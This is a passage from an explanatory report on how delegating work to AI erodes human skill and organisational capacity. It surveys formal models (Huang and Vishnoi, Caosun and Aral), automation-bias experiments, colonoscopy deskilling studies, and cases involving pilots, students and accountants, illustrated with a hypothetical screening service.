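Huang and Vishnoi helped model a worker's choice between doing a task and delegating it. Their later paper, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), models a worker who makes that choice repeatedly over a stream of similar tasks. Her skill θ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and p is the share of tasks she delegates. The AI has a fixed skill θₐ. The expected loss on each task is (1 − skill)², which is 0.36 for a person with a skill of 0.4 and 0.25 for an AI with a skill of 0.5.

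Her skill changes according to

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ].

The first term in the square brackets is what she learns from the tasks she does herself, and it is larger when she has more left to learn. The second is what she forgets because of the tasks she delegates, with Δ setting how fast. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1. Her delegation changes according to

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

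She delegates more when the AI's expected loss is lower than hers, and less when it is higher. The constant κ sets how quickly she responds. She reacts only to which expected loss is lower now, and doesn't look ahead.

If somebody fixed p, the share of tasks she delegates, only the first equation would matter, and her skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) wherever it started. When she adjusts p herself, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. It passes through a point where her skill equals the AI's and learning balances forgetting, but small deviations from that point grow.

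Huang and Vishnoi's default values are θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2, which puts the balance point at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third. Now take two people who both have a skill of 0.4. One starts by delegating 30% of her tasks and the other 5%. Stepping the equations forward gives:

| Time | Skill (starts at 30%) | Delegation | Skill (starts at 5%) | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
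| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.88 | under 0.01 |

The person who starts at 30% improves at first, but her skill peaks at about 0.43. By then she is delegating about 40% of her tasks, and she loses more skill by delegating those than she gains by doing the rest. Because she never reaches the AI's 0.5, the AI does better in every comparison and she keeps delegating more. The person who starts at 5% passes 0.5 shortly before time 1 (the units are arbitrary). After that she performs better than the AI, so she takes work back.

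For someone with a skill of 0.4, the boundary is at a delegation level of about 0.24. They recover if they start by delegating 20%, but lose nearly everything if they start at 30%.

If an employer had the first person delegate exactly 30% of the work every time, her skill would rise to 0.54 and she would overtake the AI. She loses her skill because she bases how much she delegates next on the latest comparison with the AI, not because 30% is too much to delegate.

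For a short time she also gets better results than she would have without AI. Her expected loss at the start is about 0.33, compared with 0.36 if she did everything herself. This advantage disappears before time 0.3, because she would have been learning faster without AI. By time 5 her skill is 0.35, whereas it would have been 0.80 without AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts below the AI's skill eventually does worse than if she had practised alone, although those who end up on the good side of the boundary nearly catch up.

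### Why a better AI is harder to overtake

In this model, a person takes work back only after her skill passes the AI's. The better the AI is, the more she has to improve before that happens, and she keeps delegating more until then.

With an AI skill of 0.8, the person who started by delegating 5% no longer recovers. Her skill climbs to about 0.60, which would have been more than enough against the weaker AI but is well short of 0.8. By then she delegates about a quarter of her tasks and forgets as fast as she learns. Her skill then falls, which widens the AI's lead, so she delegates more.

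Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI never moves the boundary in the user's favour. For any user who delegates at all and isn't already perfect, some level of AI skill short of perfection would put her on the wrong side. If the AI improves while she is learning, she can start on the safe side and end up on the wrong one as the boundary moves. A better AI can also keep assisted work better than unaided work for longer, so she has less reason to worry while this happens.

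High skill only partly protects a person from becoming dependent. Suppose a person with a skill of 0.8 works for a firm that makes her delegate 90% of her tasks to the AI with a skill of 0.5, and then lets her choose. She performs better than the AI, so she starts taking work back. But she is still delegating so much that her skill falls below 0.5 before she has taken back enough to maintain it, and from then on the AI performs better than she does.

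Faster forgetting lowers the boundary for everyone. If people react more quickly to their latest comparison with the AI, the boundary falls for those who are worse than the AI, because they are quicker to delegate more, and rises for those who are better.

### What the two equations assume

Huang and Vishnoi say the model describes a pattern and isn't a calibrated account of real people. Nobody measured the values 0.5, 3 and 2. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate such values from records of people's delegated and unaided work, but they illustrate the method on synthetic data.

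The two outcomes also appear in several variations of the model, including ones with random noise, an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others, people who misjudge the AI, and more than one skill. In one version, people learn from reading the AI's answers, which stops their skill from falling to zero. If that learning is as strong as forgetting, a person who delegates everything settles at half the AI's skill. These checks suggest that the two outcomes don't depend on the particular formulas, though most of the checks rest partly or wholly on simulations. All the versions assume that people forget what they delegate and delegate more when the AI is ahead, so they can't show that either assumption is true.

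The model assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually reaches a skill of 1, and so overtakes any AI that is less than perfect. This assumption matters a great deal for the screening service, whose specialists have practised for years and still err in 8% of cases. If practice could take a person only to 0.45 while the AI stayed at 0.5, the AI would win every comparison, and she would end up delegating everything even if she had started at 1%. There would no longer be a boundary between safe and unsafe starting points. But her work would end up better than without AI, and she would have lost only the ability to do it alone.

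So Huang and Vishnoi's warning that delegation eventually makes results worse applies best to learners and to experts who could still improve on the machine. It doesn't apply to a service whose system is better than its specialists will ever be. The prediction that unaided performance will fall still applies to those specialists, and there is even less to stop the decline.

### A manager who sees the loss coming

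Huang and Vishnoi's learner reacts only to the present, but foresight would not necessarily protect her. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who knows exactly how much skill AI use will destroy, and shows that she may still choose to use it.

The manager chooses u, the intensity of a worker's AI use, from 0 to 1. If the worker's skill is S, her output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

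The first term is the work she does herself. In the second, α is what the AI contributes no matter who uses it, and β is how much the worker's skill adds to AI-assisted work. The constant γ makes each additional use less productive, since people delegate the easiest tasks first. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β, because a junior employee can do it nearly as well as a senior one. Client strategy has a low α and a high β, because the AI helps only someone who knows what to ask.

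In one model, a person's skill S changes at the rate r[M(1 − u) − S], where u is how intensively she uses AI, M is the most skill she could ever have, and r is the speed of learning and forgetting. If she keeps using AI at an intensity of 0.5, her skill eventually settles at half its potential.

Using a little more AI changes today's output by α + (β − 1)S − 2γu. It also lowers the rate at which skill grows by rM per unit of use, and each unit of skill is worth V′(S) in future output. The manager's best choice balances the two:

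u* = [α + (β − 1)S − rM·V′(S)] / 2γ.

This formula produces the loop only in jobs where β is less than 1, meaning that skill adds less to AI-assisted work than to work the person does alone. In these jobs, a less skilled worker gives up less by delegating, so (β − 1)S is less negative and u* is higher. The value of an extra unit of skill, V′(S), is also lower for her because she relies on her skill for less of the work, and this raises u* further. Using AI more then reduces her skill, which leads her to use it even more.

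If β is greater than 1, AI is most useful to skilled workers. Someone who uses it heavily loses skill, so she gets less out of it and cuts back, which lets her skill recover. Everyone with the same potential settles at the same level. Caosun and Aral suggest a rough way to tell which case applies by looking at who uses the tool most on the same task. If it is juniors, the tool is probably replacing skill, and if it is veterans, the tool is probably more useful to skilled workers. A screening system that gives a yes or no without a specialist's help would have a β near zero.

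When β is low enough, the loop can split a workforce permanently. In Caosun and Aral's illustration, β is 0.3 and expertise takes about a decade to build. Workers who start with less than about a third of their potential skill end up with none, while those who start with more reach their full potential. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, a small difference at the start can lead to opposite outcomes.

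The manager's reason for accepting the loss is clearest when β = 1, meaning that AI adds the same amount whatever the worker's skill. With γ = 1, r = 0.3 and M = 1, as in one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, and α = 1, a manager who discounts the future at 10% a year chooses u = 0.125. Output rises by 11% at once, stays above its old level for about seven years, and then settles permanently 1.6% below it. At her discount rate, the early gains outweigh the later losses by about two months' worth of the worker's original output, so she isn't making a mistake. Warning her that skills are eroding wouldn't change her decision, because she has already taken the erosion into account.

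A more patient manager would accept fewer deals like this one. If α were above 1.25, AI would also raise output permanently, despite the lost skill.

### When the worker ends up worse off

A manager who will leave after three years gives less weight to those seven good years, but also to everything that follows them. Caosun and Aral assign such a manager a discount rate of 0.33, compared with 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career. In the same example, the manager would choose a u of 0.26, about twice what the worker would choose for herself.

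The worker gains u − u² a year from using the AI and loses the equivalent of 0.75u a year through lost skill, so over her career AI use is worth u(0.25 − u)/0.10 to her. Her net gain is largest when u is 0.125 and disappears at 0.25. At 0.26 she is slightly worse off than if the firm had never bought the AI, by about eleven days of output. Caosun and Aral call this outcome the *augmentation trap*. When β is 1, a worker is in the trap whenever the firm sets her AI use at more than twice the level she would have chosen.

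The trap can arise even if the manager and the worker are equally patient. A worker may value her skill because other employers would pay for it or because she likes understanding things, but a firm that cares only about its own output will ignore those benefits. A worker who chooses her own AI use can't fall into the trap, since she could always choose none. She can still harm her prospects if the hope of a promotion for this quarter's results leads her to use more AI than her long-term interests justify.

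The trap also depends on the worker's pay and job security. Caosun and Aral measure her welfare by her output, plus whatever private value she puts on her skill. If she earns a fixed salary, she gets none of the early gain, and losing the skill may hurt her only when she looks for another job, so a smaller increase in AI use could leave her worse off. If the firm guarantees her job until she retires, she may lose nothing she cares about.

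Other simplifications could make the model overstate or understate the damage. A surgeon who operates half as often probably doesn't end up half as skilled, so the model may exaggerate the damage. It also leaves out new skills, such as a programmer getting better at designing systems while she forgets the details of a language. But Caosun and Aral hold β fixed, and they note that people tend to accept a tool's output more passively as they get used to it. That would reduce β and make the loss larger than the model predicts.

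The two models also differ on recovery. In Caosun and Aral's, a person who has lost all her skill recovers half her potential in about 2.3 years if she stops using AI and r is 0.3. In Huang and Vishnoi's, she never recovers any, because their factor θ(1 − θ) is zero when skill is zero. They include that factor to keep skill within its limits, and they don't claim that people really learn this way. A service can't use either model to estimate how long its staff would take to regain their skills.

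### How AI could lead someone to learn more

Economists have also found conditions under which AI makes a person more likely to acquire a skill. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger reward later. She can become skilled only if she works without AI. She also finds it hard to resist immediate rewards, and the difficulty rises with the square of the reward she gives up.

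The results are mostly what one would fear. Someone with a long project may use AI for it and learn nothing, or drop it for a short one that AI makes easier. Even when she doesn't use AI, knowing that it could give her a quick result can make slow work so tiring that she does a short project by hand instead.

The following numbers, which are invented but satisfy Fudenberg and Levine's conditions, illustrate the surprising result. A successful short project is worth 1 and a successful long one is worth 4. Resisting the short project reduces the long one's value by 3.7 times the square of the immediate reward she gives up. Unskilled and without AI, she succeeds half the time, so the long project is worth 0.5 × 4 − 3.7 × 0.5² = 1.075. If she were skilled, she would always succeed, but the short project would then be so tempting that the long one would be worth only 4 − 3.7 = 0.3. She would do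 the short one instead, which is worth 1. Without AI, she therefore prefers to stay unskilled, because 1.075 is more than 1.

Now suppose that AI lets her succeed 80% of the time while unskilled. The short project is worth 0.8, and the long one is worth 0.8 × 4 − 3.7 × 0.8² = 0.832. AI has made her more productive, but it has also made the quick reward more tempting, which lowers the value of being unskilled from 1.075 to 0.832. If she is patient enough, she becomes skilled to escape that temptation.

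In Fudenberg and Levine's proof, she later gives up the skill and returns to being unskilled without AI, which seems an odd thing to plan. The result doesn't depend on this, because staying skilled forever is worth 1, which is still better than 0.832.

The example shows that AI doesn't have to reduce learning, but it gives employers little reassurance, since the researcher learns more only because AI has made her worse off. The result also holds only if skilled people are so tempted by easy work that they would sometimes rather not be skilled, and if the delayed reward is large. At these success rates, the long project must be worth more than 3.25 times as much as the short one.

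A simpler objection is that using a tool can improve people's own skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A screening specialist who writes down her own answer before seeing the system's might improve in the same way, because she would find out within seconds where they disagree, when before she might have waited years to learn that she was wrong, or never learned it. But this works only if she decides each file first, which takes as long as it did before the service bought the system.

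### Whether the lost skill still matters

People lose many skills without harm. In Caosun and Aral's model, if the AI working alone produces more than the worker could at her best, full automation leaves output higher even after her skill has fallen to zero. They give data entry and routine letters as examples. Nobody needs to stay able to do these tasks by hand if the machines that do them are cheap and easy to replace.

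In their model and in Huang and Vishnoi's, skill matters only for what it adds to ordinary work, because the AI never fails, becomes unaffordable or disappears. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) also includes the value of skill as a fallback. A firm whose AI outperforms its workers decides which of them to keep involved. Involving someone who is worse than the AI lowers output now but maintains a skill the firm may need later. Deskilling is then partly the firm's choice, and a profitable firm might sensibly let some workers lose their skill while keeping others in practice.

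The screening service would need to know how likely it is to lose the system and how often its specialists would make errors by then. On the earlier figures, if the system were unavailable for one year in ten, using it would still reduce total errors unless out-of-practice staff got more than 35% of cases wrong. If growing reliance raises their error rate from 8% to 15% and no further, the service loses some of the system's benefit but should probably keep using it. If their error rate rises above 35%, the handover was a mistake, even though every yearly comparison supported it.

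The service can't tell from its ordinary results which of these is happening. The specialists make few or no decisions of their own, so their decline hardly shows in the error count. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that people's loss of skill may stay partly hidden while the tasks are familiar and appear when the tasks change. It builds a simulation around this hypothesis, in which people learn only a little from work they do with AI. The service can't tell from its accounts either. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which extends Caosun and Aral's trap to whole cohorts of staff, finds that savings on wages rise whether or not the organisation is still training the experts it will need.

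Caosun and Aral propose an experiment that would test much of this. A firm would randomly vary how much its workers use AI, and measure how well they work without it at the start and every six months. If the firm then let workers choose how much to use it, and Huang and Vishnoi are right, workers of equal skill who had started with different levels of delegation could grow further apart in skill each year. If they instead all recovered to about the same skill, that could be because the tool rewards skill enough for the loop to correct itself, as in Caosun and Aral's model when β is above 1, or because nobody started beyond Huang and Vishnoi's boundary. Either way, the firm could probably still correct an early mistake of that size.

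## What studies find about skill and attention under automation

The models of growing reliance assume that people lose the skills they stop using. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* why such a loss would do the most harm when things go wrong. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she pointed out that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to take over when the machine fails.

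Taking over from an automatic system usually needs more skill than routine running, because something has probably gone wrong by then. But the operator has had less practice than when he ran the plant himself. He may overcorrect, and then he can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or he misjudged his last adjustment. He also starts without an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency there may be no time for that.

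Watching the machine doesn't keep operators in practice, and they will probably watch it badly. Even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also asked how operators could judge a computer's decisions when the plant had installed it because it made better decisions than they did.

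The screening service's specialists would be in a similar position if the system decided the 8,000 routine files and sent them only the 2,000 complex ones. They would stop seeing the ordinary files that remind them what normal looks like. Their successors might be even worse off. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills.

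Her paper makes an argument and reports few measurements. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. They argue that users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention and gradually lose the skills they would need to catch a mistake. They report no new data either.

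A supervisor may miss a mistake because she has stopped paying attention, because she has lost a skill she once had (*deskilling*), or because she never learned it, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in *AI as Teammate*. Anyone planning to go back to human decisions needs to know which it is. A supervisor who has only stopped paying attention could do the job tomorrow, while one who has lost the skill needs practice, and one who never had it needs full training.

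### Missing what the machine misses

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a classic experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges for events that required a button press. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

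Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. Students without the aid missed an average of 3% of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 41%. The students with the aid obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time.

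According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), results like these should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If the aid had failed on 20 events instead of 12 and students had trusted it just as much, the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out.

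The aid was worth having, but the students often failed to catch its errors. The same could be true at the screening service. In the earlier example, specialists working alone would correctly judge 460 of the 500 cases the system got wrong. If they saw the system's answer first, and followed it when it was wrong as often as Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, they would correctly judge only about 160.

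Those were students taking part for course credit, but professionals make these mistakes too. In a simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1998), airline pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Adding a second person doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Skitka compared pairs with people working alone, the pairs were no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

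Wrong advice can mislead experienced doctors in the same way. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists assessed about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%, so experience gave only partial protection. The gap between these figures overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct ones presumably made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone.

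Training about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. He cautions that the evidence of such harm comes from single or weakly designed studies. The review also covers a trial in which physicians ignored good advice, so telling them to trust AI less would not have helped. Those with access to GPT-4, an older model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone.

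### Colonoscopies on the days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a separate trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations on the AI-free days with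 those from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. If the two groups of patients were alike, about 39 people in the later group had an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

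The doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in finding serious growths.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. But they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

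Workload may be a bigger problem. The researchers counted 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 over a similar period afterwards, excluding the first 100 at each centre. Of the later examinations, 734 used the AI. If the doctors were that much busier, they could have become less thorough even without AI.

Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months, while still doing about half their examinations without AI. A change in effort or attention seems more likely. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes the researchers as saying that exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. There is also some eye-tracking evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the image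 when AI is on, and they could carry that habit over to days when it is off.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, suggest that doctors had moved their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They think this is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, and call for rigorous trials.

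Their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics also raises a problem with the AI's track record. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points compared with examinations without it. But some doctors in the comparison groups may have become worse at finding adenomas unaided because they had already been using AI. If their unaided rate had fallen by six points, as in Poland, the detection rate with AI would be only about two points higher than that of doctors who had never used it. Nobody knows how often this happened. A manager can avoid the same mistake by measuring how well her specialists decide before they first see the system's answers.

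### Two studies that found no loss

Researchers in Norway and Japan have since looked for the same effect and not found it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a Japanese study that lasted three years, much longer than most research on this question.

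| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53 |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, with and without AI | 4,712, with and without AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | Before it arrived, then on AI-free days | Before using it, then after its removal | Throughout the three years |
| What they detected without AI | Adenomas: from 28.4% to 22.4% | Polyps of at least 5 mm: from 28.3% to 27.2% (experienced), from 31.9% to 36.3% (inexperienced) | Adenomas: rose among doctors who already found many, no significant change among the rest |

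After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the changes in Norway were small enough to be due to chance. Of the six experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps after using the AI and three found more. The group's detection rate could plausibly have changed by anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A drop as large as the one in Poland is therefore fairly unlikely in this group, but the study can't rule out a smaller one.

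The results could all be right. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, and the Polish doctors showed no decline in finding advanced adenomas. If using AI mainly makes doctors overlook small growths, the Norwegian researchers would have missed the effect. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they largely ignored it, they would not have come to rely on it much.

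Pedersen and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation, in which unaided detection falls while doctors are using AI and recovers once they stop. On average, the experienced doctors' examinations after the AI was removed took place about four months later than those with it, so any recovery would have taken months, not years. But showing that a skill has recovered requires measuring unaided performance before, during and after the use of AI. The Polish researchers measured it before and during, and the Norwegian researchers before and after, so there may never have been a loss to recover from.

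The Japanese result is reassuring about the long run, but doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. Those who already found many adenomas might have improved even faster without AI. It is also unclear how a loss or gain in skill would affect patients. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cases of colorectal cancer or deaths from it.

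### What pilots and accountants forgot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised.

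Without the usual automation, pilots made more frequent and more serious mistakes in the thinking that manual flight requires: keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. This suggests that their skills suffered partly because their attention drifted, not just because they flew less by hand.

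However, hand skills don't always survive. In their reply about the colonoscopy study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. But if Casner and colleagues are right about which skills fade first, a simple test of hand flying could make a pilot look readier than she is. Deciding a screening case relies almost entirely on the kind of thinking that Casner's pilots found harder, so the hand skills they kept should give the screening service little reassurance.

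The longest exposure to automation was in office work. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, one without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They were professionals doing their real jobs, and they no longer knew how to do the tasks, so inattention is a less likely explanation than it was in Poland. But the study covers only one group of accountants, and some of what they had forgotten may have been procedures that a colleague could explain in an afternoon.

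None of these studies shows how often the screening service's own specialists would err after years without practice. As a rough illustration, suppose the share of cases they get right fell by about a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did. It would drop from 92% to about 73%, so they would err in about 27% of cases. If the service had to do without the system one year in ten, the handover would still prevent errors overall, because the break-even point in the earlier example was a specialist error rate of 35%. But if the system's own error rate were 7% instead of 5%, the break-even point would be 17%, and the handover would cause more errors than it prevented.

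### Learning with an AI at hand

The evidence about people who are still learning comes from better experiments but less realistic settings. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutor version of it, or only their usual materials, and then took an exam without AI.

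Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI during practice, but 17% lower in the exam. They had apparently used the chatbot to get answers, so they did less of the work that would have helped them learn. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that the chatbot was helping.

The tutor version used the same model, but the researchers had worked with teachers to write instructions for it to offer hints without giving away the answer. Students who used it scored 127% higher in practice than students who had no AI, but did about as well in the exam. The tutor therefore prevented nearly all the harm, but the higher practice scores came mostly from its help during the lesson rather than from anything extra the students had learned.

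Professionals can also learn less when an AI helps them. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with a software library that was new to them. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would most need to check an AI's work.

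The engineers had not known the library before the study, so this result is not evidence that AI makes experienced programmers forget how to program. The quiz also came right after a single task, so nobody knows whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write everything, but the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

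Trainees in real jobs learn for longer than one lesson, and they usually have supervisors and patients to learn from. The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when it began. They found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using the AI and 39.5% while using it. After the AI was taken away, the researchers found that the doctors detected polyps about as often as they had at the start, once differences such as the patients' age were allowed for. The unadjusted rate was higher, at 36.3%, but the patients were older by then, and older people have more polyps.

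That result may not be harmless, because an average of 17 months passed between the trainees' first and last examinations in the study, and one might expect a trainee to improve in that time. The AI could have kept them from learning, or they could have had little left to learn about spotting polyps. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. The study had no comparison group of similar trainees who never used the AI, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

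## How organisations and markets lose the ability to go back

An organisation can become dependent on a system even if none of its staff lose any skill. Suppose the screening service hands its routine files to the system and keeps its five specialists in practice on appeals. They stay as skilled as before, but the service stops hiring trainees because it has no routine files for them to learn on. One specialist retires every two years. After eight years only one is left, though her error rate is still just 8%.

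How quickly the service could rebuild its team depends on how many people are left to teach. If a trainee has to work beside a specialist for a year, and a specialist can teach only one trainee at a time, three specialists could restore a team of five within a year. One specialist would need three years, even if each trainee began teaching as soon as they qualified. Once she retires, the service can only hire people who trained somewhere else. The system's error rate has stayed at 5% throughout, so the service can't tell from its results that going back has become harder.

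### Posts, trainees and procedures

Employers may already be taking on fewer juniors. *The Capability Transfer* cites American payroll data showing that, by June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same jobs showed no comparable gap. The cause is disputed. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mainly to a cooling economy, and the OECD finds that language models have probably played a limited part.

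Even if AI is the cause, nobody has yet observed a resulting shortage of experts. In the paper's model, a firm that stops training loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Those dates depend heavily on how fast AI takes over work that now needs experience, which nobody has measured.

Some knowledge, such as a regulator's habits or the reason for a decision made in 2019, is useful only inside one organisation. A specialist hired from another service might be excellent and still not know why this one rejects certificates from a particular clinic. Perhaps the clinic issued forgeries years ago and has since changed hands. If the system learned the rule from old decisions, it will keep rejecting the certificates, and nobody will know that the reason no longer applies.

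Procedures change too. A service might shorten its application form to the questions the system uses, and after five years its files would lack the information a specialist needs. The files would also contain the system's past scores, which a specialist could easily mistake for facts about the applicant. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that leftovers like these keep influencing decisions after an organisation has withdrawn a system. The argument is plausible but mostly conceptual. One of his two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and he acknowledges that no public evidence shows whether it had a lasting effect on how the company hires.

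Dutch tax officials used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry found that they had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud. In 2021, after officials had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This is strong evidence that switching off a system doesn't undo the harm, but it isn't evidence that officials had forgotten how to work without one.

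### A company that had to do the work by hand again

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes accountants who could no longer do routine tasks after more than a decade of automation. They worked for a Finnish IT and accounting services company with almost 1,000 employees. They had used a specialised program to calculate depreciation, the value that assets such as machinery lose each year. Finnish rules let a company record depreciation in its accounts in one year and claim it for tax in another, so somebody has to keep track of the difference. The program did this, filled in the tax forms and prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

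Neither the auditors nor the tax office complained, so the accountants had good reason to trust the software. They went to seminars on changes in tax law but didn't always learn much, since they knew the software would apply the changes anyway.

In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting package that didn't automate this work. Managers ignored some of the accountants' requests for features, and the accountants didn't request some functions they needed because they didn't know the old program had been performing them. One function, which the company left out as a "luxury feature", had allocated the differences in depreciation to the right assets. The accountants discovered this only when balance sheet figures didn't match, and by then two years of allocations were missing.

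One accountant had forgotten how to do the work, and another, who started after the program arrived, had never learned it. The company had also lost its list of the steps involved, and a manager can't arrange training for a step that nobody knows exists.

The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, and checking their new calculations against old cases they could still view in the program. They also wrote manuals, took courses, and paid the program's supplier for advice on the hardest cases. One of them, who had done mostly basic accounting, now spent most of her time on depreciation.

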